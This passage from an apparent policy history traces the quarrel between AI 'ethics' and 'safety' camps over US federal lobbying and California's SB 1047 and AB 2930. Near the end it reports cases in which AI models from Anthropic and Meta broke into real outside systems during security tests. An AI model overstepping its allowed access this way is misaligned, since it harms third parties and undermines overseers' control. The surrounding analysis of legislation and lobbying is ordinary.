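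In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" and said they should not distract Congress from harms Americans were already suffering, such as racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. She accepted that a doomsday scenario was a risk worth considering. She called for legislation that included compulsory testing and reporting, impact assessments, protection of civil rights and data, and the option of not using an AI system that failed its assessment. She argued that these rules would also help with later dangers, since it was only because researchers could test a model that they had learned it could devise new poisons.

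Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, complained that people who predict the end of humanity offer "minimal or no data" and warned that their alarm could lead to "misguided regulations that could stifle innovation". A senator who accepted the point about evidence could therefore use it to support Haven's bill or to oppose any bill.

### The campaign led by IBM and Meta

In May 2024 Politico described a campaign, led by IBM and Meta, to persuade lawmakers that AI was a business opportunity and that strict rules would help China. Other backers included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the political network funded by the billionaire Charles Koch. Politico reported that companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules and "get lawmakers to worry about China instead".

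Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer and counts himself in the safety camp, added details that month in *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*. Chris Padilla, an IBM lobbyist, had told Politico that the company had around ten full-time lobbyists working on AI. Hashim counted thirty for Meta. IBM's AI Alliance, a coalition that Hashim considered little more than a lobbying operation, was paying for advertisements in Politico and events at Davos. Two Koch-funded groups, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Abundance Institute, were trying to undermine President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Both camps had supported the order, which covered discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities.

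Much of the lobbying was educational. Lobbyists brought slides and briefing papers and offered to explain the technology, according to the Associated Press's 2024 report *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, published by ABC News. Craig Albright, the chief lobbyist of a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, said they were "pushing on an open door". The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm took the same approach. Its head of government relations, Varun Krovi, said that answering technical questions builds trust because the lobbyist is not asking for a vote.

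Most of these lobbyists wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States need not copy the EU's AI Act. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who works on AI in the House, said the "constant theme is don't do what the EU has done". That argument applies to the whole Act, including the parts the ethics camp liked best.

### Nick Clegg and the problems of today

Meta came closest to adopting the ethics camp's argument. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, spoke on BBC radio on 1 November 2023, the morning an international AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. According to *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (Forrest, 2023), he compared fear of AI to the moral panic over video games in the 1980s. He wanted to stop "proximate challenges" from being "crowded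 out" by speculative predictions, and said it made more sense to regulate uses of AI than the technology itself.

Clegg (2024) repeated the point in January in *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand*, writing that future risks deserved preparation, "but we shouldn't let that distract from the challenges that need addressing today". He described current systems as databases with "a gigantic autocomplete capacity", which recalls the "stochastic parrots" of Gebru, Bender and their co-authors. In the version that Hashim quotes, Clegg contrasted "speculative future risks" with current problems, and his example of a current problem was the "transparency and detectability of AI-generated content".

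Clegg did want one of the rules that usually go with this argument. At Davos he called common rules on watermarking "the most urgent task facing us today" and said that if he were still a politician he would "force the pace" (Krupa and Hersey, 2024, *AI watermarking ‘most urgent task’ for regulators, Meta’s Clegg warns*). The "Stochastic Parrots" authors wanted watermarks too, but their other demands, on exploited workers, data theft and concentrated power, are more awkward for Meta. A watermarking standard would cost the company comparatively little, since it was already developing one with other firms.

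The same essay also weakens the claim that the larger risks were remote. Clegg said superintelligence belonged to science fiction, but he reported approvingly that Mark Zuckerberg's long-term aim was to "build general intelligence" and release it openly. A company can plan for a system it thinks is decades away, but announcing the plan makes it harder to treat questions about the system's dangers as a diversion. Clegg also disliked the size thresholds usually used to decide which models need extra scrutiny, and City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept* quotes him calling them "crude". Meta gave its models away, so it had a commercial reason to prefer rules on how models are used, though Clegg said openly that this approach was in the company's interest.

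Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the BBC that Clegg was "absolutely right" to raise the threat to elections. He listed bias, disinformation and deepfakes among the risks the summit would discuss.

### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen rejected both camps. In October 2023, the month of Politico's first investigation, he published a manifesto in praise of technology that claimed society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for sixty years. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reprints his list of the names he said this campaign goes by. "Existential risk" comes first, and further down are "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", along with sustainability and social responsibility. The article argues that he could have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself, but spoiled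 it with the list.

People who treat "tech ethics" as an enemy can't easily present themselves as defenders of people harmed by algorithms. Andreessen's lobbyists challenged the safety camp's premises directly. Hashim says they told lawmakers that interpretability, the problem of working out how a model reaches its answers, had been "resolved", which was false. Arnold and Toner heard much the same from large technology companies and investors in general, who warned about innovation and China and played down both present and future harms. Meta and IBM, the two companies leading the campaign, sometimes talked about present harms, though their allies mostly didn't. Clegg did so for Meta, and Montgomery had earlier done so for IBM when she told the Senate about "real risks right now".

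### What lawmakers said and what each side spent

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had helped lead the Senate's inquiry into how to regulate AI. By May 2024 he was telling Politico that he was "apprehensive about constraining innovation". He also said that the more people learned about some AI models, the more comfortable they were that the government's existing steps were largely appropriate. Hashim thought they had learned this in private meetings with lobbyists, but that is a guess. Young was on good terms with the investors, though, and discussed open innovation and American leadership with Casado on stage at Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summit.

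In his two remarks to Politico, Young talked about innovation and said that enough had already happened. Neither remark echoed Clegg, and Young did not say that Congress should leave extinction aside and protect people from biased software.

The companies had much more money than the nonprofits. The table gives federal lobbying totals for 2023. The company figures come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) and the other three from a *Time* report that Espiritdescali reposted on a web forum. Organisations do not have to break down their spending by subject, so the totals also cover matters such as privacy and children's online safety.

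| Organisation | Federal lobbying in 2023, all subjects |
|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million |
| Google | $12 million |
| Microsoft | $9 million |
| Information Technology Industry Council (trade group) | $2.7 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $950,000 |
| OpenAI | $260,000 |
| Mozilla Foundation (civil society group) | $120,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $80,000 |

Meta's lobbying spending rose to $24.2 million in 2024. The increase was about sixty times what the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had spent in 2023. Spending by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI rose to $1.7 million each, while Google's and Microsoft's barely changed.

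These totals are incomplete for both sides. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told *Time* that reported lobbying covers only conversations with staff about specific laws, so the companies probably spent more than they disclosed. The fellowships do not count as lobbying either. The Horizon Institute started with $2.9 million, slightly more than the industry council spent on lobbying in all of 2023, so the safety camp had a stronger position in Washington than the $80,000 figure suggests.

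Lobbying on AI grew quickly. Henshall (2024) reported in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* that the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found 1,332 lobbyists working on these subjects in 2022, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, or more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists that year. When each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 total. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026).

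### Did the quarrel help the companies?

Hashim's article replied to Raji, Venkatasubramanian and others who said the safety camp was trying to derail regulation. He thought these critics had picked the wrong opponent, because the safety groups' budgets were tiny compared with those of companies that wanted no binding rules. He accused "Big Tech" of dividing and conquering, citing Clegg as an example, and asked whether anyone believed that Meta, "of all companies", cared about present harms. He wanted the two camps to unite behind measures they both supported, such as compulsory evaluations and standards.

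Someone in the ethics camp could reply that a criticism's soundness doesn't depend on who repeats it, and that Clegg's saying policy should follow evidence of harm doesn't make the idea wrong. Haven had given her reasons to the Senate five months before Hashim wrote, and none of them depended on what Meta thought. Asking researchers to stop criticising a theory because a company might quote them would also make it harder to find out whether the theory is right. Haven's full statement is no use to a company that wants to avoid regulation, because most of it is a list of rules.

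Both arguments hold up because Hashim was writing about political effect and Haven about where the evidence lay. But Hashim's suggestion that Meta was "stoking infighting" goes further than his evidence. Clegg used a quarrel that was already under way. The ethics researchers had made the distraction charge months before he did, and nothing in Hashim's article shows that a company prompted them.

### Why Congress passed no general AI law

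Lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press that the campaign had succeeded, citing the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. That overstates the campaign's effect, because ordinary deadlock explains some of the inaction. Congress fails to pass most bills, and it had debated a general privacy law for years without passing one. 2024 was also an election year, with a Republican House and a Democratic Senate.

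The lobbyists' arguments about China and innovation explain more of Congress's inaction than the one they borrowed from the ethics camp. They apply to every kind of rule, so a lawmaker who accepts them has a reason to vote against both a licence for frontier models and a ban on discriminatory software. Young's stated worry was about innovation, and the warning that Beyer kept hearing, against copying the EU, is just as general. The argument borrowed from the ethics camp, taken literally, supports legislation on present harms. It can help to defeat a safety bill, but it can't explain why Congress also passed no general law of the kind Haven wanted.

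Congress's handling of AI-generated content suggests that concern for present harms was not steering it. Clegg had called rules on such content the most urgent task of all, and some lawmakers wanted a law on deceptive images before the November election. The problem was clearly not speculative, so this would have been the easiest bill to pass if present harms had been the priority. The Associated Press reported that neither chamber was likely to pass AI legislation before the election.

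The quarrel may have done more damage by keeping the two camps apart. Arnold and Toner argue that it prevented a united front, and that unlikely allies can have unusual influence in Washington. Dozens of AI bills stalled, and the summary document from Schumer's forums recommended little that was concrete beyond more funding for AI. A joint campaign might have added firmer recommendations to that document, perhaps the independent audits or incident reporting that both camps wanted. It would still have faced opponents with far more money and a Congress that was reluctant to act. Both camps supported Biden's executive order, which is an encouraging sign for joint campaigns, but the order did not have to pass Congress.

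Tanglis and O'Grady wrote in early 2026 that Congress had still failed to regulate AI in any meaningful way. The states moved faster, and in 2024 some of the same companies and investors lobbied against California's frontier safety bill, SB 1047.

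## California's frontier safety bill SB 1047, 2024

In September 2023, California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, announced a bill that would require developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers. He introduced the full text, SB 1047, the following February. It got further than any federal proposal on frontier models. The state Senate first passed it 32 to 1, both houses approved a final version at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the weeks before the veto, a member of Congress used the ethics camp's main complaint against the bill, and business groups repeated it.

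### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on extra data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million worth of computing power.

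The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

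Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and publish a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general and could not have punished employees who reported dangers.

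"Reasonable care" is the usual standard in negligence cases and means acting as a sensible person would in the same position. A court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of others building similarly powerful models. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, before any damages.

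Under SB 1047, developers would have judged the risk of their own models and would not have needed permission to train or release them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed that the bill created no licensing regime. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "remarkably light-touch" for the same reason. The bill required less of developers than OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed in the US Senate in 2023, but OpenAI opposed it and, according to Fortune (2024), argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

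The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Trade associations led the opposition. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the American lead in AI, objections that did not depend on any view about discrimination or deepfakes.

### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

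Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, seldom wrote to the state legislature about its bills. On 7 August Lofgren (2024) told Wiener that his bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and job losses. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties, but ample evidence that discrimination and misinformation were already a problem in Californian communities.

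This was the ethics camp's distraction charge, now made by a legislator with a long record on AI policy. Lofgren also raised objections about open models and the state's economy. She liked the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but she wanted the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. She did not suggest adding a duty to test for discrimination, and she named no other bill that would deal with the harms she had listed.

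In his reply of 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) explained that Congress often bundles proposals on one subject into a single package, while California legislators take them one at a time and don't expect one bill to deal with every risk from AI. They had started the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration. Wiener described nine that he supported and added that a number of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those nine, though he didn't name the companies.

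The list is evidence against Lofgren's charge that SB 1047 came at the expense of work on present harms, at least for deepfakes. Eight of the nine bills dealt with synthetic images, voices or text, including election advertising and child sexual abuse material. The ninth, AB 2930, addressed discrimination by requiring impact assessments of automated decision tools. None concerned the environment or jobs. Lofgren could fairly have replied that California was doing much more about deepfakes than about biased software. That would have been a reason to strengthen AB 2930, but it is hard to see how shelving SB 1047 would have helped.

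Wiener also objected to the word "existential". He said his bill dealt with tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, which could be catastrophic without threatening the species. The bill's definition of critical harm supports him, since $500 million of damage is far less than extinction. But Lofgren had some basis for associating the bill with extinction, because its supporters had used that fear when it helped them. One of the bill's sponsors was an arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement, and the Assembly committee's analysis had praised the bill as a framework for facing a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

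Bengio, Hinton and their co-signers, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had a different answer to investors who called the risks science fiction. If the risks were fictional, they wrote, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. That is true of liability, since a company will never pay for a disaster that cannot happen, but developers would have had to pay for the protocol, the audits and the tests whether or not the danger was real.

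### How business groups used the argument

Two days after Lofgren's letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) applauded her and joined the opposition. It said the bill "overly emphasizes hypothetical risks while neglecting critical issues like misinformation". CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the state's chamber of commerce, repeated her sentence the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later cited her letter in its own letter to Newsom. A business lobby that complained about neglected harms in its own name would have invited questions about its record on them. Citing a senior Democrat let it make the same complaint with less risk.

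On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked the governor to veto the bill. In their letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they contrasted "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" with misinformation, disinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. Discrimination, which was second on Lofgren's list a week earlier, is missing from that passage. It is also missing from a letter of 19 August, which gives scams and nonconsensual pornography as examples of demonstrable misuse. Lofgren may only have been choosing shorter examples, but the omitted ones, including discrimination, are harms that employers, landlords and other ordinary businesses can cause.

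At the end of August, eight groups went further and asked Newsom in a joint letter to veto the bill: NetChoice (2024), Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) presented them as a diverse coalition of tech and business organisations. The groups called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical", pointing out that nobody had yet misused a foundation model, the general kind of model behind chatbots, to cause mass casualties. They considered the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real".

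The eight groups repeated the ethics camp's doubts about catastrophe but argued for the technology industry's interests instead of rules on present harms. They quoted the House Democrats, but on a different point, that developers cannot control what users do with their products. They came closest to addressing present harms when they said that laws should punish people who misuse AI and that the legislature had advanced several bills to do so. They did not endorse any of those bills or mention discrimination. A law against misuse would also not cover most of the ethics camp's concerns. An employer who buys biased hiring software, for example, is usually using it as the seller intended.

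### What the cited research found

Lofgren cited one source for her sentence about mass casualties, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper with 25 authors from universities, nonprofits and companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues examined a narrower question than hers, which is how much danger a developer adds by publishing a model's weights, compared with what people can already do using closed models, web searches and other tools. They call this added danger the marginal risk.

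To measure it, they drew up six steps for a study of misuse: name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show how much open models add to the risk, consider how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published studies, on subjects ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They concluded that research was "insufficient" to describe the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. They warned that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but does not by itself show that open models increase the risk.

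Lofgren wrote about advanced models in general, but the paper covers only open ones. A larger problem is that she used the lack of good studies as grounds for calling the risk hypothetical. The lack of proper measurement is not evidence that a danger is small, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure it. Their paper does not support either side on existential risk, because they state in a footnote that they did not consider AI takeover.

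Still, "little scientific evidence" was a fair description of part of the research in early 2024. The paper called the evidence weak for several kinds of misuse, and it cited two studies in which language models gave people little more of the information needed for a biological attack than the internet already did.

The paper would have better supported Lofgren's concern that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that open developers would find it hard, perhaps impossible, to meet duties to answer for downstream use. Lofgren instead cited the paper to defend open models against a speculative charge, but its clearest example of added danger was nonconsensual sexual imagery, one of the real harms on her own list. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had already done demonstrated harm there. They thought it too late to stop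 such models from spreading, and preferred action against the specialised versions and the images themselves.

The eight groups handled their evidence worse, presenting a university's publicity as the conclusion of the research. They told Newsom that "the latest independent academic research" had concluded that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and so pose no existential threat. Their footnote cites ScienceDaily, which republishes press releases. Their claim nearly repeats the opening of the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), which announced a study by researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt.

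According to that announcement, the team ran thousands of experiments on "emergent" abilities, meaning those a model shows without being trained for them. They found that three ordinary things could explain the results: the model's memory, its skill with language, and its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author, concluded that people need not fear a model suddenly doing something unexpected and dangerous. The announcement also said that larger models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, but later models have gained them.

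Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't fit the sentence it was meant to support. The groups had just been writing about third parties who might use a model to kill many people. Such a person would give the model instructions, so it matters little whether the model could have come up with the idea on its own. The University of Bath said in the same announcement that people could still misuse the technology. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, added that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

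Tayyar Madabushi did agree with the groups about legislation. He thought it was premature to regulate over "perceived existential threats", and said such fears divert attention from genuine issues. He gave fake news and fraud as examples of existing misuse, which the groups left out when they quoted him on extinction.

They were right in August 2024 that no model had helped to cause mass casualties, but "entirely theoretical" is now harder to defend. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported a similar case. These break-ins did not cause deaths or damage on the bill's scale, so the catastrophe remains hypothetical, but models have already behaved in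 ways that might lead to one.

### Where the ethics camp stood

On 19 August, after the legislature had amended the bill, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another House Democrat from Silicon Valley, wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly, Robert Rivas, asking him not to pass it (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They cited ethics researchers to support their request. In their view, testimony that Emily Bender had given to the House Science Committee in October 2023 contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. They also cited a paper by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe as evidence that researchers disagreed about what AI safety covers.

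Both sources predate SB 1047, so neither is a judgement on it. Bender testified some months before Wiener introduced the bill, and Raji and Dobbe presented their paper at a workshop in 2020. Bender and Raji may well have disliked the bill, since both had criticised the safety camp. But a researcher can reject the theory behind a bill and still want many of its provisions. SB 1047 required independent audits, incident reports and published safety protocols, and Janet Haven, who did not believe predictions of doom, had wanted similar rules from Congress. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Raji signed none of the letters discussed here. Lofgren and the business groups used the ethics camp's argument without showing that its leading researchers wanted the bill defeated.

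Some organisations outside the safety camp also supported the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from labour organisations and a number of technology companies. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the eventual veto on the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry" that wanted to keep its profits and its freedom from regulation. Her criticism is close to the ethics camp's concern about concentrated power. Her group could support a bill about catastrophic risks because it would have made large companies answerable to the public.

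Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, was less impressed by SB 1047. In a report on a round of committee decisions, it described the bill's purpose as preventing "Terminator 2 from coming true" and said legislators had also "defanged" AB 2930. If legislators had been acting on the complaint about neglected harms, AB 2930 should have come out of that round stronger.

### What the August amendments removed

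The bill changed most on 15 August, in the Assembly's appropriations committee, and Anthropic was fairly clearly the main author of the changes. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic (2024) had sent the committee a long letter headed "support if amended". The company had been one of the first to write a safety policy of the kind the bill would require, and it agreed that AI might soon make catastrophes possible. It objected to the state enforcing standards before any harm had happened, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It wanted the law to let companies write their own protocols and to make them share liability if a bad protocol led to a disaster.

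Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that legislators had accepted proposals from Anthropic and others. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill that went to the governor. The description of the changes comes mostly from *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

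| Anthropic's request, 23 July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new state office | Abolished; an existing agency took over its main tasks |
| End most enforcement before harm occurs | Civil penalties for developers' safety violations only after harm or an imminent threat; courts could still order a developer to stop |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in liability | Added |
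| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove uniform price schedules for computing power and models | Removed |
| Set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning (or 10% of the original model's cost, if greater) | $10 million minimum added |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

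Others had asked for some of the same changes. Calvin credited start-ups and larger companies with getting the uniform pricing provision removed, and opponents worried about bureaucracy with getting the Frontier Model Division removed. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" also answered a general complaint that no developer could promise how a model would behave. But the most important concession, the limit on penalties before any harm occurred, had been central to Anthropic's proposal.

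On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and his company's version. In that second letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain and listed its remaining worries. Amodei thought companies like his could manage the burden.

In July Anthropic had called catastrophes "still hypothetical", and Lofgren also used the word "hypothetical". Both believed that the science of AI safety was immature. Lofgren concluded that California should wait, but Anthropic wanted the state to demand honest plans and use the threat of liability to make companies improve them. Anthropic argued that its version of the bill should appeal even to sceptics, because they could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, at their own risk.

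None of the amendments added anything on discrimination, misinformation or jobs, and none of the objections they addressed came from people asking for that. This is only weak evidence that the present-harms argument had no influence in the legislature, because someone who thinks a bill is about the wrong subject can't easily fix it with an amendment. The argument was therefore more useful for defeating the bill than for changing it. But the documented weakening of SB 1047 before it reached Newsom followed from objections about enforcement, cost and open models, the most detailed of which came from a company that took catastrophic risk seriously.

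### Open models, cost and the state economy

Lofgren's objection about open models would apply even if the risks the bill addressed were real. She argued that companies would stop releasing their models openly if they were liable for what others did with them, and that small firms depend on open models. She cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, that advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being.

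She was wrong about one detail, or at least about the final text. She wrote that developers would need a "kill switch" for models that other people had built products on. Wiener replied that the duty to shut a model down applied only while the developer still possessed it. In the Assembly committee's June summary, that condition covered only modified versions of a model, not the model itself, which may explain the confusion. The final definition applied it to both.

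The August amendments helped people who adapt open models by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning from the bill's duties. The amendments did less for a company such as Meta, which trains very large models and publishes the weights. It would still have had to take reasonable care that cheaply modified copies did not enable a catastrophe, although it could not monitor or recall them. Calvin noted that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker. That limit reduced the problem for open developers but did not remove it, and their objection was one of the better arguments against the bill.

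The eight groups were right that the bill's $100 million threshold was ambiguous. It depended on the "average market price" of cloud computing, which could be difficult to establish because large customers negotiate private discounts. A developer near the threshold might not have known whether the law applied to it. That is a reason to rewrite the definition, but it is little evidence about the burden on companies well above the threshold. Anthropic expected to be one of those companies and thought the burden was feasible.

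The most widely shared argument against the bill was about the state economy. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from two technology trade associations, put it second, after innovation. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco mayor London Breed opposed the bill, and Fortune reported that they were echoing the industry's concern about California's lead in AI. Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state, as Meta had recently withheld one from Europe.

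Wiener answered that companies would gain nothing by leaving California, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. He added that people had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law and had been wrong. His answer did not address companies that might stay but withhold a product. Bengio and his co-signers thought it absurd that a large developer would give up the world's fifth-largest economy over basic safety tests. Whether SB 1047 would have eliminated jobs in California has nothing to do with whether legislators should worry more about pathogens or about biased hiring software.

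### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He thought the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model and lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

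He did not accept that the dangers were theoretical, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He also rejected the view, held by OpenAI and many members of Congress, that such rules should be left to the federal government. He thought a California-only law might be justified if it was based on evidence. He did not mention open models.

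Newsom's message contains some traces of Lofgren's argument. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days, and he twice wrote of protecting the public from real or actual threats. The phrase "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" also appears in her letter of 7 August, so Newsom or someone on his staff had probably read it. But he used the phrase to describe the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security, which is part of the safety camp's agenda. His own list of current risks included deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and disruption at work, but not discrimination.

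The complaint about how people use a system is closer to the ethics camp's thinking, which IBM and Meta had already borrowed on this point. Regulating by use makes sense for a hiring tool, which is harmless until an employer relies on it, but less sense for a model that can help design a pathogen, because the danger begins as soon as the wrong person has access, whatever the developer intended.

Newsom objected to the threshold on the grounds that small models can be as dangerous as large ones. That argument supports a law that covers more developers, while most of the lobbyists, including the trade groups, wanted the opposite. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's suggestions while the text could still be changed.

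The veto message does not show which reason was decisive. Newsom had political and economic grounds for a veto that were unrelated to present harms. Pelosi and eight House Democrats from California opposed the bill. Before the veto, KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* noted that he had recently signed an agreement with Nvidia and questioned how willing he was to regulate AI. The argument about neglected harms made a veto easier to defend, since it let him appear active on AI while rejecting the session's most contested bill. Showing that he would have signed the bill without that argument would take much more evidence than a shared phrase.

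Lofgren welcomed the veto the same day. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she asked for federal action and a framework based on "empirical data". She did not mention discrimination or deepfakes. Newsom appointed a group of experts to study frontier models and suggest workable rules. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53, his next bill on the subject, alongside the group's report.

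## Discrimination bills opposed by the same groups, 2024–2026

While business groups were telling California's legislators that SB 1047 neglected present harms, the legislators were also considering AB 2930, a bill on algorithmic discrimination. This was one of the risks that Zoe Lofgren said SB 1047 ignored, so anyone who shared her complaint could have supported AB 2930. Sixteen organisations took a position on both bills, and ten of them opposed both outright.

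### What AB 2930 would have required

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered automated decision tools, meaning AI systems that make or could change important decisions about a person, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, health care, schooling and criminal justice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024) gives examples of what she wanted to prevent. Amazon had abandoned a recruiting program that learned to mark women down from ten years of mostly male résumés. A 2021 investigation had found lenders 80% more likely to reject Black mortgage applicants than similar white ones.

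The bill changed several times. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024) describes the late June version, which divided the work between a tool's developer and the "deployer" that uses it. Suppose a software company sells a hotel chain a program that scores job applicants. Before the sale, and every year afterwards, the company would have had to write an impact assessment explaining the program's purpose, the data it collects, how the company had checked that it works, and the risk that it would discriminate. If the assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the company could not have sold the program until it had dealt with that risk. The hotel chain would have needed its own assessment unless it used the program unaltered and as intended, and the developer had met its own obligations.

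The hotel chain would also have had to tell applicants in advance that it was using the program, what the program measured and how the result would affect the decision. After the decision, it would have had to explain the main factors to each applicant and let them correct wrong data. Applicants could have opted out and asked for another procedure only if the program alone made the decision and an alternative was technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 55 employees would not have had to do assessments unless their tools affected at least 1,000 people a year.

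A company that failed to hand over an assessment on request would have risked a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, with each day of use counting as a new violation. For discrimination itself, public prosecutors or the state's Civil Rights Department could have asked a court for $25,000 per violation after giving 45 days' notice. A company that fixed the problem in that time would have avoided a court order, though not necessarily the penalty.

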